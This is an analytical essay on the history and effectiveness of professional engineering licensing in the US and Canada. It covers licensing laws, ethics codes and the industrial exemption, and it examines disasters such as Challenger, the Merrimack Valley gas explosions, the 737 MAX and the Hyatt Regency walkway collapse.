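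The commission blamed errors of judgment by two engineers: Peter Szlapka, who designed the bridge, and Theodore Cooper, the consultant who approved the design. It did not accuse them of lacking the ordinary knowledge of their profession, neglecting their duty or trying to save money. It also found that engineers did not yet know enough about how such large members behaved under compression. Cooper was one of the leading bridge engineers in North America, so an entrance exam is very unlikely to have kept him off the job.

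Manitoba and Quebec had passed acts on the engineering profession in the 1890s, before the collapse. Most provinces passed new acts in 1920, more than a dozen years after it, and Ontario followed in 1922. By then the national society, the Engineering Institute of Canada, had drafted a model act. The disaster may have helped engineers make their case, but the society's campaign is the better-documented cause of the new laws.

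Canadian engineers receive an iron ring at a ceremony called the Ritual of the Calling of an Engineer, where they take an oath about their obligations. H. E. T. Haultain, a mining engineer at the University of Toronto, called for an oath in 1922, the writer Rudyard Kipling composed it, and the first engineers took it in 1925. Decatur Professional Development (2025), a training company for engineers, teaches that design flaws led to the ceremony, which simplifies this history. The organisation that runs the ceremony denies the common belief that the first rings came from the wreckage of the Quebec Bridge. The oath has no legal force, and taking it does not give anyone a licence.

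### Protection or monopoly?

If disasters explain only a few of the laws, Friedman's theory that insiders want to keep out competitors is worth considering. The main alternative is that states licensed practitioners because customers needed help choosing them. As knowledge became more specialised and people moved to cities, fewer customers knew a practitioner's reputation or could judge the work. Law and Kim (2005), in *Specialization and Regulation*, tested both explanations on American licensing laws of the late nineteenth and early twentieth centuries and concluded that the evidence favoured the second.

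The working paper behind that article, Law and Kim (2004), covers eleven occupations between 1880 and 1930. For each occupation the economists estimated how likely a state was to adopt a law:

log[P/(1 − P)] = λ + θU + πL + ρL²

P is the probability of adoption, and λ is a constant. U is the share of people living in cities, which stands in for how anonymous the market was. L is the number of practitioners per thousand residents, which stands in for the occupation's political weight. The squared term is included because a very large group may be harder to organise.

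Urbanization made states significantly more likely to adopt licensing laws for architects, lawyers, doctors and vets, but not for engineers. The number of engineers seemed to matter more. The estimated coefficients are π = 1.51 on engineers per thousand residents and ρ = −0.16 on the square of that number, so going from one engineer per thousand to two multiplies the odds of a law by e^(1.51 − 0.16 × 3) ≈ 2.8. But π has a standard error of 0.93, which makes it much less certain than the three stars beside it in the table suggest. When Law and Kim let the background chance of adoption change over time, the estimate fell to 0.33 and was no longer significant. The equation also has no term for disasters, so it does little to explain why engineers in particular got their laws, though the study is more persuasive about doctors.

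Law and Kim also tested whether licensing slowed the growth of each occupation. They found that it did for architects, dentists, doctors and veterinarians, but found no significant effect for engineers. This counts against the idea that engineers won themselves a monopoly. But Law and Kim suspect that for most occupations the standards were low or the boards ineffective. If so, the laws would have kept out few incompetent practitioners.

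They suggest that the public cared less about licensing engineers because firms hired most of them and could judge their work. This reasoning makes sense for clients, but not for strangers whom a bad design puts at risk.

### What engineers wanted from a licence

Engineers disagreed about licensing for decades, and some objected even to written ethics. In 1877 Gabriel Leverich, secretary of the American Society of Civil Engineers (ASCE), proposed a resolution declaring it unprofessional for engineers to stay in a job where their employers overruled them "in matters involving serious risk to property and life". The board refused, declaring it "inexpedient" to instruct members in their private professional duties. Hoke (2007), writing as ASCE's general counsel, explains that its leaders saw conduct as a matter of personal honour and found the resolution unnecessary at best and insulting at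 worst. An engineer who resigned over a dangerous design could therefore expect no official support from ASCE.

ASCE finally adopted a code of ethics in 1914, partly because engineers wanted the same standing as doctors and lawyers. According to *New Look at the Code of Ethics*, the original code was nearly a copy of the 1912 code of London's Institution of Civil Engineers. Its six articles required members to serve clients faithfully and accept no hidden payments. They barred members from maliciously damaging another engineer's reputation, taking over a job that was going to somebody else, undercutting a colleague's known fee, or boasting in advertisements. Members also could not review another engineer's work for the same client without that engineer's knowledge or consent, unless that engineer had left the job.

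None of the articles in the 1914 code mentioned the public. Hoke (2011) compares the code to "business etiquette". Hoke (2014) describes a hypothetical company that hires an engineer, who finds that its waste disposal breaks the law and may harm people. The company does nothing and reminds the engineer of a confidentiality agreement. An engineer who kept quiet might have satisfied the 1914 code but would violate the modern one. ASCE did not tell its members to "hold paramount the safety, health, and welfare of the public" until 1976. In the same decade it also dropped the articles against undercutting and taking over jobs, to comply with a Justice Department decree against limits on price competition.

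ASCE's leaders came to accept licensing for defensive reasons. Members were debating it in print by 1901 (Whinery, Crowell and colleagues, *Civil Engineering Practice*). After a licensing bill was introduced in New York, the society's president warned members that such laws were coming whether they liked them or not. Bensel (1910), in *Transactions of the American Society of Civil Engineers, Vol. LXX, Dec. 1910*, urged ASCE to shape the laws before other associations did so in ways that might make engineers look ridiculous.

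Mining engineers resisted licensing more strongly. *Colorado Condemns Law Licensing Engineers* (1919), from the American Institute of Mining and Metallurgical Engineers (AIME), printed a letter from Colorado members who wanted that year's law repealed. They said the legislature had passed it without the knowledge of any national society. They objected that an engineer from another state now needed a licence even to examine a mine, and that foreigners could not get one at all. They also pointed out that a licence earned in one branch of engineering allowed its holder to practise any other, which could mislead the public. The objection about foreigners fits Friedman's theory well.

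Age divided engineers too. In *State Registering and Licensing of Engineers*, Condron (1920) reported that older engineers generally saw no need for licensing, while younger ones thought it would bring prestige. A speaker at NCEES's 1929 meeting suggested that many older men were reluctant because they had learned on the job or left school long ago and were not confident that they could pass an exam.

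David Steinman, a suspension bridge designer who founded NSPE in 1934, said registration laws were "necessary for the safety of the public" but also for "the good name of the profession". He campaigned against titles such as "radio engineer" and "social engineer". He also warned engineers about New York's architects, who had got the law changed so that only architects could design buildings costing more than $10,000. The desire for status does not make the safety argument false, but it helps explain why engineers put so much effort into restricting who could use the word "engineer".

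### The model law and the common exam

Under the new laws, most boards did not recognise one another's licences. In November 1920 seven of the ten existing boards met in Chicago to address this and founded the organisation that became NCEES. They discussed a uniform law drafted by the Engineering Council, a joint body of engineering societies. AIME's *Abstract of Model Law for Licensing Engineers* (1920) recommended the same draft to its reluctant readers as "the most innocuous law" available. After years of argument, NCEES adopted its own model law in 1932, and by 1935 most new state laws were based on it. NSPE's *100 years engineering licensure* counts 17 more states that passed licensing laws between 1935 and 1940 and gives NSPE members part of the credit.

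States did not always enforce their licensing laws. Indiana's board had the power to prosecute but no money to collect evidence. When Florida's board hired an investigator in the 1920s, it found about 200 people advertising as engineers without registration. Roughly 100 took the exam, and the rest left the state. New York's engineering society wrote to 129 people whose telephone-directory advertisements broke the law. Eighty-two changed their advertisements, and only six got a licence. California had a permanent staff and by 1937 had revoked about 30 licences, but NCEES calls it an exception.

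The exams were also weak. An NCEES committee surveyed them in 1929 and found that three boards gave only an oral exam, six only a written one, and eight both. Most of the tests were too easy even for a recent graduate. NCEES then set up a national bureau to certify engineers' qualifications, but it didn't require an exam for graduates with four years' experience or anyone with twelve years of distinguished practice.

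Steinman pushed for a demanding three-day exam, and NCEES approved one in the mid-1930s, but few boards followed it. In 1936 C. T. Olmsted of Michigan's board argued that everybody should sit a written test. Many engineering graduates had failed Michigan's, some repeatedly, so a degree alone did not prove that someone knew the fundamentals. He added that oral exams favoured candidates with pleasing personalities. But many distinguished older engineers refused to be tested, and Daniel Mead of ASCE joked that he probably could not pass.

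States adopted common exams only after every state had a licensing law. Eight northeastern states gave the same test to 277 engineering students in 1955. Thirty states gave the first national Fundamentals exam in 1965, which had 30 questions on ten subjects, and a national Principles and Practice exam became available the next year. McGuirt reports that all the boards were using both exams by 1984, which was 77 years after Wyoming passed its law.

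## Engineers outside the licence: the industrial exemption and the employer

Most American engineers are not legally required to pass the licensing exams. The industrial exemption, which applies to work on an employer's own products or facilities, covers most of the people who design cars, aircraft and chemical plants.

Swenty and Swenty (2023), in *A Study of EAC-ABET Civil Engineering Accreditation Curriculum Requirements and Exemption Provisions*, trace the exemption to a campaign that industrial companies began in 1940. The companies asked legislatures to exempt their employees instead of fighting licensing laws outright. Some exemptions must be older, because NCEES has wanted to abolish them since 1937. Golden (2017), in *NSPE Makes Progress in Campaign Against Exemptions*, mentions another explanation, that industry accepted the original laws in exchange for the exemption. Each account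 could be true of different states.

Manufacturers had practical reasons to want the industrial exemption. A company with factories in six states did not want to license its engineers in each one, or to need a licensed engineer's approval for every change to a product. Machine Design's *Engineering Licensing-Exemptions Put the Public at Unnecessary Risk*, an article against the exemption, says that in return employers would take responsibility for their engineers' work and be liable for the deaths and damage it caused.

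Florida's statute is fairly typical. It bans unlicensed practice in general, then exempts several groups, including full-time employees who design their company's manufactured products and those who work for regulated utilities. Bracken, a Florida engineer, explains that licensing is necessary when an engineer serves the public and no federal or industry regulator protects the public's safety. On that reasoning, a consultant who designs a school roof needs a licence, but an engineer who designs brakes for a car company doesn't, because federal regulators set standards for brakes.

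Swenty and Swenty read the licensing laws and rules in force in January 2023 and counted how many states exempted each group:

| Exempt group | States |
|---|---|
| Manufacturing engineers | 38 |
| People in defence, space or aerospace | 38 |
| Aircraft manufacturers under federal aviation authority | 36 |
| Federal employees | 34 |
| Employees of private utilities | 32 |

The average state had 13.7 exemptions of all kinds. Arkansas had 3 and Virginia had 26, and one state exempted golf course designers. Federal courts have held that state licensing laws do not bind the federal government, though some agencies, including the Army Corps of Engineers, still require a licence for senior posts.

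### How many engineers hold a licence

NSPE's recent figure of about 28% is close to the older ones. Swenty and Swenty give 30% for 1978, when the country had about a million engineers. McGuirt put the figure at about a third in 2007, or nearly 450,000 out of nearly 1.5 million.

The number of licences overstates the number of licensed engineers, because many engineers hold licences in several states. *How Many Engineers are Licensed in the United States*, published by PDH-Pro, a company that sells courses to engineers, cites NCEES data showing 931,640 licences in 2022. Of these, 494,542 belonged to residents of the state that issued them, which is a better guide to the number of licensed people. Dividing that figure by NSPE's total of 1.8 million engineers suggests that about 27% are licensed. The share of working engineers who are licensed is probably a little lower, since some licence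 holders have retired or moved into other jobs.

The national average hides large differences between branches. Sixty-four percent of the people who took the Principles and Practice exam in 2021 chose one of its five civil engineering versions, although the country employs roughly as many mechanical engineers as civil ones. The state's own count, *Total Licensed MA Professional Engineers and Land Surveyors* (2024), shows the gap widening in Massachusetts:

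| Branch | January 2003 | October 2024 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Civil | 5,497 | 7,836 | +43% |
| Mechanical | 2,924 | 2,551 | −13% |
| Electrical | 2,231 | 2,074 | −7% |
| Industrial | 166 | 17 | −90% |

Civil engineers often submit plans to public authorities, which require a seal. Most engineers in manufacturing never submit such plans, and Golden writes that the vast majority of them get no encouragement from their employers to become licensed.

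### Layton's thesis

The historian Edwin Layton argued in *The Revolt of the Engineers* (1971) that employment by business had kept American engineering from becoming an independent profession. As professionals, engineers were expected to use their own judgment and answer to their colleagues and the public, but their employers expected loyalty. The employers usually prevailed, partly because successful engineers were promoted into management. Executives therefore held many of the senior positions in the engineering societies. In the 1910s, reformers such as Morris Cooke, Philadelphia's director of public works, tried to free ASME from the influence of the electric utilities, but their movement had largely failed by the end of the 1920s.

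Some of the history of codes and licensing fits this account. In 1877, ASCE refused to tell members to resign when employers overruled them on matters of life and death, and a manufacturer's vice president later misused ASME's boiler code to harm a competitor.

The sociologist Peter Meiksins argued against Layton in 1988 that many ordinary engineers of the period cared more about pay and status than about freedom from business. In *Thinking Like an Engineer* (1991), the philosopher Michael Davis objected instead that a salary cannot by itself disqualify engineers as professionals, since they have nearly always worked for large organisations. In his view, a code of ethics helps an employee resist pressure, because an engineer who refuses to approve something unsafe can expect other engineers to refuse too.

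Davis's argument works only if that expectation is correct. If the employer can find one engineer who will say yes, the others' refusals achieve little. Davis's main example was the decision to launch the space shuttle *Challenger*, in which a company's vice president of engineering gave way.

### Challenger, 1986

Morton Thiokol, a contractor in Utah, made the shuttle's solid-fuel booster rockets. Rubber O-rings sealed the joints between each booster's segments. On the evening of January 27, 1986, Thiokol's engineers told NASA by telephone that the cold expected the next morning could stiffen the rings and let hot gas escape. They recommended against launching below 53°F, the temperature of the coldest previous launch. NASA managers objected strongly.

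Thiokol's managers asked for a break to talk in private. Two engineers, Roger Boisjoly and Arnie Thompson, repeated their warnings. Jerald Mason, a senior executive, then told Robert Lund, the vice president of engineering, to "take off your engineering hat and put on your management hat". The managers voted without the engineers and reversed the recommendation. The next morning, *Challenger* broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven people on board. The presidential commission on the accident concluded that Thiokol's management had changed its position "to accommodate a major customer".

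NSPE cites *Challenger* as a case in which non-engineers overruled engineering judgment. But Lund was in charge of engineering at Thiokol. He understood the objection and had supported it earlier that evening, but he gave it up under pressure. Entrance exams do not test whether an engineer will stand by a judgment when pressed to drop it.

A legal duty might have helped more. If the launch had needed the seal of a licensed engineer in responsible charge of the boosters, and Lund had been that engineer, he could have told Mason that the law did not let him decide as a manager instead of as an engineer. He would also have risked losing his licence by approving the launch.

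This might not have been enough, for two reasons. First, NASA already required Thiokol to put its recommendation in writing. Allan McDonald, the company's senior representative at the launch site, refused to sign it, but another manager, Joseph Kilminster, signed it in Utah and faxed it. A seal would have stopped the launch only if nobody else at Thiokol could have supplied one. Second, the evidence was less clear that night than it looks now, since gas had leaked past the O-rings on a warm launch at 75°F as well as on the cold one. If a board had later judged Lund by what competent colleagues would have done, he could have argued that the data were inconclusive.

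The steamboat law of 1852 dealt with this problem more directly, by making captains and owners liable when a captain overruled the engineer. Nobody at Thiokol risked similar liability by overruling Boisjoly. The company later gave up $10 million in fees, and NASA had the joints redesigned.

### The Merrimack Valley gas explosions, 2018

The gas network in Lawrence, Massachusetts, carried gas at low pressure straight to people's stoves and heaters, and no house had a device to protect it from a surge in pressure. Valves called regulators let gas in from high-pressure pipes. They measured the pressure in the local network through small pipes called sensing lines, opening when it fell and closing when it rose.

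In 2018 Columbia Gas of Massachusetts was replacing an old cast-iron main with a plastic one, but the sensing lines for one group of regulators were still attached to the old main. On September 13 a crew disconnected the old main from the network. As its pressure dropped, the regulators opened fully and sent high-pressure gas into the pipes still in use. The network had two regulators in series there as a precaution, but both took their readings from the old main, so both failed together. Fires and explosions in three towns killed one person, sent 22 to hospital and damaged 131 buildings.

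The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency that investigates accidents, found that the crew had followed its instructions. Its *Overpressurization of Natural Gas Distribution System, Explosions, and Fires in Merrimack Valley* (2019) attributes the explosions and fires to the company's weak engineering management, which produced instructions that did not mention the sensing lines. The engineer who prepared them had joined the company in 2014, soon after college, and did not yet have enough experience to take the PE exam.

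The young engineer's supervisor and the director of field engineering, both licensed engineers, had approved the project. But Massachusetts exempted utilities, so neither had to seal the plans, and neither was in responsible charge of the work. Both told investigators that they had not checked every step.

A required seal could well have changed this. The supervisor had spent most of his career in gas engineering, and a legal duty to supervise the design would have given him a strong reason to read the plan closely. Nobody would have had to defy an employer, as Lund would have at Thiokol.

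Still, the seal would have had to make up for a badly organised company. The digital maps that the engineer used did not show the sensing lines. The department that looked after the pressure regulators took no part in the project's formal reviews. A construction leader mentioned in a 2016 email that the lines had to move, but then signed reviews of a plan that left out the move. The NTSB thought that a review by every department, together with a PE's seal, would probably have caught the omission, but it did not estimate the effect of the seal alone.

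The network could also have had better protection against a surge. The NTSB had investigated a nearly identical accident in El Paso in 1977. It now recommended that federal rules require protection that no single mistake could defeat. Columbia's parent company, NiSource, began equipping all its low-pressure networks with automatic pressure controls, which work even when the person who wrote the plan has forgotten something.

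Prosecutors charged the company. Columbia Gas pleaded guilty to breaking federal pipeline safety law and paid a $53 million fine, and NiSource sold its Massachusetts gas business.

### What the states did about gas

In November 2018 the NTSB urged Massachusetts to end its exemption for all public utility work. The governor signed an emergency law on December 31, but it covers only natural gas. It requires a professional engineer's stamp on plans for work "that could pose a material risk to public safety", as quoted by ACEC/MA, the state's association of engineering companies. The state's utility regulator decides which work qualifies.

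NiSource adopted a similar rule across its subsidiaries. It told the NTSB that sealing every routine job would cause too much delay, so it required seals only for complex projects, such as replacing a main with more than two connections to the existing network. The Lawrence project would have needed a seal, since its crew had already made twelve connections.

In September 2019 the NTSB asked the other states with exemptions to remove them for gas projects. CBS News' *NTSB Recommends Stronger Gas Regulations After Merrimack Valley Explosions* reports the agency's complaint that every state requires a licence to cut hair, while 31 let people design a gas system without an engineering licence. The NTSB later corrected its count to 34. That number is still uncertain, because the statutes are hard to compare. For example, the NTSB's list includes Arkansas, which Swenty and Swenty describe as having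 almost no exemptions.

The governors of the 31 states received letters asking for an update within 90 days, according to NSPE's *Federal Safety Agency Challenges License Exemptions* (2020). Virginia made the clearest change with a law, approved in April 2020, that requires a licensed engineer to be in responsible charge of any gas pipeline project that may present a material risk to public safety. The law narrowed the exemption without ending it, according to NSPE's *Old Dominion Enacts Law on PEs and Pipeline Safety* (2020), and FindLaw shows that the provision was still in force in January 2025. A New York bill with the same material-risk test passed the state Senate in May 2019 and then died in committee, according to LegiScan's *NY S02935* (2019). Swenty and Swenty counted 32 states that still exempted private utilities in January 2023, which suggests that few others had followed Virginia.

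Congress did not insist on a licence either. In a pipeline safety law of December 2020, it directed federal regulators to make gas companies have qualified people certify their construction plans. The certifier could be a licensed engineer, for example, or another employee with the necessary knowledge and experience.

Whether a pipeline's designer is licensed can depend on who employs them. Oil & Gas Journal's *Watching Government* explains that interstate pipeline companies commonly use licensed engineers, mainly because they hire outside consulting firms for specialised work. A local utility, whose pipes run under people's homes, can often do without a licensed engineer if it designs the pipes in-house.

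### The Boeing 737 MAX, 2018 and 2019

Aircraft engineers seldom need a state licence, but the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must certify every new aircraft design. It lacks the staff to check everything itself, so it delegates much of the work to the manufacturer's employees. At Boeing these authorised representatives examined designs and test results and decided, on the government's behalf, whether the designs met federal rules. Boeing paid their salaries and, from 2009, chose them.

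The 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted further forward, which changed how it handled. Boeing compensated with software called MCAS that could push the nose down automatically. The software relied on one sensor at a time, although the aircraft had two. On October 29, 2018, a false reading led MCAS to push the nose of a Lion Air plane down repeatedly until it crashed into the Java Sea, killing 189 people. On March 10, 2019, the same software contributed to the crash of an Ethiopian Airlines flight that killed 157.

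A committee of the House of Representatives reported in September 2020 that Boeing had assumed pilots would react to a mistaken MCAS activation within four seconds. But in 2012 one of its test pilots had taken more than ten seconds in a simulator and judged the result catastrophic. Authorised representatives who knew about this did not tell the FAA. The committee also obtained a 2016 company survey in which 39% of the representatives who responded perceived undue pressure.

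These representatives were in much the same position as licensed engineers employed by a company. Boeing selected them for their expertise, and they had personal authority to approve or reject a design and were supposed to put their duty to the public before the company's interests. This did not stop MCAS, which is evidence that a licence alone would not do much. A state licence would have had one advantage, because an engineer keeps it after leaving the company, whereas a representative's authority came with the job at Boeing. However, it would not have replaced the income of someone who lost that job.

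In December 2020 Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. It gave the FAA the power to approve each representative and made it illegal for a manufacturer's supervisors to interfere with their work. Manufacturers now have to tell the FAA about systems like MCAS, and the FAA has to check the assumptions behind critical new features before it delegates their approval. Congress did not require the representatives to be professional engineers.

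The reforms reduced the representatives' dependence on Boeing without removing it. In February 2024, an expert panel created by the Act reported that Boeing had reorganised how the representatives were managed, which left fewer opportunities for retaliation, but that some remained, particularly in decisions about pay and furloughs. Boeing had meanwhile redesigned MCAS to compare both sensors, so the system's safety since then provides little evidence about whether the new delegation rules work.

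As in Massachusetts, the main legal consequences fell on the company. Boeing admitted in 2021 that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS, and agreed to pay $2.5 billion, most of it to airlines and victims' families. A jury acquitted the only employee prosecutors charged. A judge dismissed the criminal case against Boeing in November 2025, at the government's request.

### The case for the exemption

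*Industrial Exemption* (2014), a statement from ASME's public affairs arm, supports the exemption only for companies with proper insurance and adequate safeguards. It argues that these companies have enough at stake in the safety of their products to protect the public, so requiring engineers to hold licences in several states would burden them and their employers without making anyone safer. The American Institute of Chemical Engineers endorsed the statement.

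The argument from liability is stronger for manufacturers than for the small firm that designs a dam. A large company can pay for the harm it causes, and it expects to keep selling the product. Suing an individual engineer for a defective car would recover very little. But the threat of liability reduces only the dangers that managers recognise and take seriously. Columbia Gas had a strong financial reason to prevent explosions in its customers' houses, but it still lost track of the sensing lines.

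Defenders of the exemption can also point out that federal regulators already check many dangerous products, with aviation as the best example. Between February 2009 and January 2025, no accident on a US passenger airline killed more than one person, although few of the engineers who designed the aircraft needed a state licence. This suggests that a designer's licence matters less when regulators strictly certify the product, though it doesn't show that aviation would be safe without any licensing, since pilots and mechanics need federal licences.

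Federal rules are not equally good everywhere, however. The NTSB found that the gas network in Lawrence met the federal requirements for protection against excess pressure, so the rules had a gap that a careful engineer might have filled. Federal agencies can also require licensed engineers for particular tasks without waiting for the states. After the *Deepwater Horizon* oil rig exploded in 2010, Golden notes, the Interior Department required a PE to certify certain changes to the casing and cement of offshore wells.

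The last argument is that large teams design modern products, so no single engineer can vouch for the whole design. That was true of the 737 MAX, where knowledge about MCAS was scattered among pilots, software engineers and safety analysts. An engineer's seal on the finished design might have been a formality. But scattered knowledge contributed to the failure, and someone with the time and authority to gather it might have noticed that one faulty sensor could bring down the aircraft. A licensing law can require a company to name such a person, but the company still decides how much time and information that person gets.

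ASME also offered in its statement to reconsider if the state boards made licences easier to transfer and agreed on similar continuing education requirements, so part of its objection is to dealing with fifty different boards.

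## Disciplinary boards at work, from the Hyatt Regency to the 2020s

The structural drawings of the Hyatt Regency hotel in Kansas City carried a licensed engineer's seal, which the plans for the gas project in Lawrence did not need. So when two of the hotel's walkways fell in 1981, Missouri regulators knew whom to hold responsible.

The hotel had opened a year earlier with three walkways hanging from the roof of its lobby. The fourth-floor walkway hung directly above the second-floor one, and the third-floor walkway hung off to one side. On the evening of July 17, 1981, between 1,500 and 2,000 people had come to the lobby for a dance. The fourth-floor walkway broke away from its supports and fell onto the crowd along with the walkway below, killing 114 people.

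### One rod or two

Steel rods from the roof held up the ends of the cross-beams under each walkway. In the original design, a single rod ran from the roof through the fourth-floor beam to the second-floor beam, and a nut under each beam kept it from sliding down the rod. During construction, the steel fabricator replaced each long rod with two shorter ones. The first ran from the roof to the fourth-floor beam, and the second hung from that beam, four inches further in, and held up the second-floor walkway.

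Suppose each walkway puts a load P on each rod:

- With one long rod, the nut under the fourth-floor beam carries P and the nut under the second-floor beam carries P. The top of the rod carries 2P, but neither connection carries more than P.
- With two rods, the second-floor walkway pulls down on the fourth-floor beam. The nut under that beam now has to carry both walkways, or 2P.

The load on the roof is 2P in both cases, which may be why the change looked harmless. Similarly, if two people are hanging from a rope and the lower one grabs the other's ankles instead, the rope carries the same weight, but the upper person's grip has to hold twice as much.

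Federal investigators at the National Bureau of Standards built copies of the beams, loaded them until they failed, and reported the results in *Investigation of the Kansas City Hyatt Regency Walkways Collapse* (1982). The steel design rules behind the city's building code implied that a connection should hold at least 1.67 times its design load before breaking.

| Each fourth-floor connection, in kips | Original design | As built |
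|---|---|---|
| Design load under the code | 20.3 | 40.7 |
| Strength expected under the code | 33.9 | 68 |
| Estimated actual strength | 20.5 | 18.6 |
| Actual strength as a share of expected | 60% | 27% |

The original design also violated the code, but the Bureau concluded that it would have held the load on the walkways that evening. As built, the walkways could barely support their own weight. The most heavily loaded connection carried about 18.9 kips from the weight of the walkways and at most 2.5 kips from the people on them. The total, 21.4 kips, was 31% of the 68 kips the connection was expected to hold. Some later accounts wrongly give that 31% as the connection's actual strength.

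### How the mistake got through

The fabricator, Havens Steel, proposed the second rod because of problems making the original design. Daniel Duncan, the project engineer at the structural engineering firm G.C.E., approved the change. Hoke writes that Duncan gave his approval by telephone on the understanding that Havens would send a written request, which it never did. Havens then got busy and passed its detailed drawings to an outside firm, which assumed somebody had already designed the connection and did no calculations.

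The Missouri Court of Appeals' *Duncan v. Missouri Board for Architects, Professional Engineers & Land Surveyors* (1988) describes several later chances to catch the error. A technician at G.C.E. asked Duncan about the change, and Duncan replied that two rods were "basically the same as the one rod concept". When an architect asked too, Duncan said the new arrangement was sound, though he had not done the necessary calculations. Jack Gillum, the firm's president, had put his seal on the structural drawings without checking them or making sure somebody else had.

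The clearest warning came in October 1979, when part of the lobby roof fell during construction. Poor workmanship had caused the collapse, but the owner paid G.C.E. an extra fee to check the design of the whole atrium. Gillum promised to look personally at every connection in the hotel. G.C.E. then reported that it had checked the walkways and found them "satisfactory", although it had checked only the roof steel.

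City inspectors were unlikely to find the mistake. A newspaper found that they had spent 18 hours and 20 minutes at the site during 28 months of construction, according to Flatland's *New Perspectives Emerge on Hyatt Regency Skywalks Collapse*. Bernhardt's (2016) article for structural engineers, *Hyatt Regency Skywalk Collapse Remembered*, says that Gillum had asked three times for an engineer on site. Bernhardt thinks that an on-site engineer might have noticed the connection.

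### Who answered for it

Nobody went to prison. A grand jury found no evidence that the designers had broken the law, and the county prosecutor closed his inquiry in late 1983 for "insufficient evidence". The main federal lawsuit was settled in January 1983, before trial. Flatland reports that insurers eventually paid about $150 million.

The licensing board filed its complaint in February 1984. A separate state tribunal, Missouri's Administrative Hearing Commission, held 27 days of hearings and wrote a 442-page decision. Under NCEES's *Model Law*, the board would have heard the case itself. The commission found that the state could discipline both engineers and their firm, and left the penalty to the board, which revoked all three licences in 1986.

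The Commission found Duncan guilty of gross negligence, which it defined as conduct showing "a conscious indifference to a professional duty". It held Gillum responsible for Duncan's failures as well as his own. Their main defence was that structural engineers commonly left the design of steel connections to the fabricator. Gillum added that he could not be held responsible for drawings made by people he had no authority over.

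The Missouri Court of Appeals rejected both arguments in 1988. Under the state's statute, engineers who sealed any plan for a project were responsible for all the project's engineering unless they attached a signed statement excluding particular documents. Gillum had attached none. The court held that professional custom could not override the statute, so evidence of the custom was irrelevant. This standard was stricter than customary care, since an engineer could do what competent colleagues did and still lose a licence.

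The judges also saw that the board could not discipline Havens's employees, who worked for a manufacturer and so did not need licences under the industrial exemption. If G.C.E. had been able to hand them responsibility along with the work, no licensed engineer would have answered for the part that failed.

The engineers also argued that one of their errors, specifying the wrong grade of steel for the rods, had not caused the collapse. The court replied that discipline did not depend on the cause of the collapse, or even on whether a collapse occurred. The engineers had failed in their duty once they approved the unsafe design. In principle, then, a board can punish dangerous work before it hurts anybody. In this case, the board filed charges two and a half years after the deaths, and the appeal took until 1988.

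Gillum also belonged to ASCE. Its Committee on Professional Conduct recommended expelling him, but the society's board suspended him for only three years, finding him "vicariously responsible" but not guilty of gross negligence or unprofessional conduct. The Missouri tribunal found him guilty of both. The engineers who judged a fellow member privately were more lenient than the state tribunal, where outsiders decided the facts. Hoke describes the ASCE case as perhaps the first real test of the society's 1976 rule that public safety comes first.

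Losing their licences could keep two engineers off future projects in Missouri, but it did nothing to catch other people's mistakes, which rules on checking could do. Bernhardt notes that a congressional report prepared partly because of the collapse suggested structural inspections of critical components, and that the International Building Code, a model for local codes, now includes them.

### Citicorp Center, 1978

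In 1978, three years before the Hyatt collapse, the structural engineer William LeMessurier discovered a serious weakness in one of his own buildings. Citicorp Center, a 59-storey tower in Manhattan, stands on tall columns under the middle of each side instead of the corners. The joints in its steel frame were bolted, although LeMessurier had planned on stronger welded ones. After a student's questions led him to recheck the design, he calculated that winds hitting the tower diagonally could overload the bolts. He estimated that a storm expected about once in 16 years could bring the building down if a power cut disabled the device that damped its swaying.

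LeMessurier told his insurers, the architect, Citicorp and then the city. Over the next few months, welders covered the joints with steel plates at night, while officials prepared a plan to evacuate the area. Citicorp's public statements called the work a precaution and said there was no danger. A newspaper strike helped keep the story quiet. Most people who worked or lived nearby learned of the risk in 1995, when Joe Morgenstern described it in *The New Yorker*.

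LeMessurier kept his licence, and engineering teachers have often held him up as a model. He deserves much of that praise, since he reported a mistake that could have ruined him. But licensing is supposed to protect strangers like the people in the surrounding streets, and nobody gave them the chance to stay away. The risk of people being hurt in a panic during the repairs might justify a few weeks of secrecy, but not seventeen years. Engineers at the federal standards agency have since questioned whether diagonal winds were as dangerous as LeMessurier believed, so it is uncertain how close the tower came to disaster.

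The repair depended on a willing engineer, a wealthy owner and a cooperative city government, with no involvement from a licensing board.

### The Florida International University bridge, 2018

In March 2018 contractors moved the main span of a concrete footbridge into place over a busy road near Miami. Cracks had already appeared at one end of the span, and they grew over the next few days. Denney Pate, the bridge's engineer of record at FIGG Bridge Engineers, left a voicemail about the cracks for a state transport official, but said the firm saw no safety problem. The official did not hear the message until after the bridge collapsed.

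On the morning of March 15, FIGG's engineers met the contractor, the university and a state representative at the site and again said that the cracks were not a safety concern. The road stayed open. That afternoon, a crew was tightening steel rods inside the cracked part of the bridge when the span fell onto the traffic, killing six people.

The NTSB concluded in 2019 that FIGG had underestimated the load on the joint that failed and overestimated its strength. An outside firm had reviewed the design but analysed only the finished bridge, not the stages of construction. The agency also blamed FIGG, the contractor, the inspection firm, the university and the state for failing to stop work and close the road.

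The Florida bridge collapse is harder to explain away than the gas explosions in Massachusetts, because the bridge had licensed engineers, sealed plans and an outside review. But everyone relied on the firm that had made the design mistake to judge whether the cracks mattered. The NTSB recommended that Florida require a bridge site and the road beneath it to be closed as soon as structural cracks appear. Such a rule would have helped because it would not have depended on the designer's opinion of its own design.

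Pate did not go through a long public hearing like the one in Missouri. Posters on an engineering forum reported that he had voluntarily given up his licence and retired (samwise753, *FIU Pedestrian Bridge*). One pointed out that he could therefore say no board had ever revoked it. The federal government penalised the firm more heavily, barring FIGG from federally funded work until 2029.

### Everyday discipline

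Boards spend much of their time on cases that never make the news. One Florida engineer sealed documents for two timber footbridges in Boca Raton that did not meet acceptable engineering practice. According to the Florida Board of Professional Engineers' *Zeyn B. Uzman, PE*, the engineer settled the case and received a reprimand, two years' probation and a $2,000 fine. The costs of the case were $2,634.

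Settlements like this save the board a hearing, but they can take years. The Florida Board of Professional Engineers' *Final Order Adopting Settlement Stipulation* (2026) closed another engineer's case in February 2026, and the case number appears to date from 2023. An engineering director who reads such rulings for a national firm wrote in PDH-Pro's *Florida PE Disciplinary Cases* that engineers got into trouble through mistakes, oversights and poor judgment, and that many violations were easy to prevent.

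Counting these cases would not show how much dangerous engineering there is, because boards depend heavily on complaints and very few people can recognise an unsafe connection in a finished building. The Hyatt walkways stood for a year without anybody filing a complaint about them. A low number of sanctions could mean that engineers are careful, or that nobody is checking their work.

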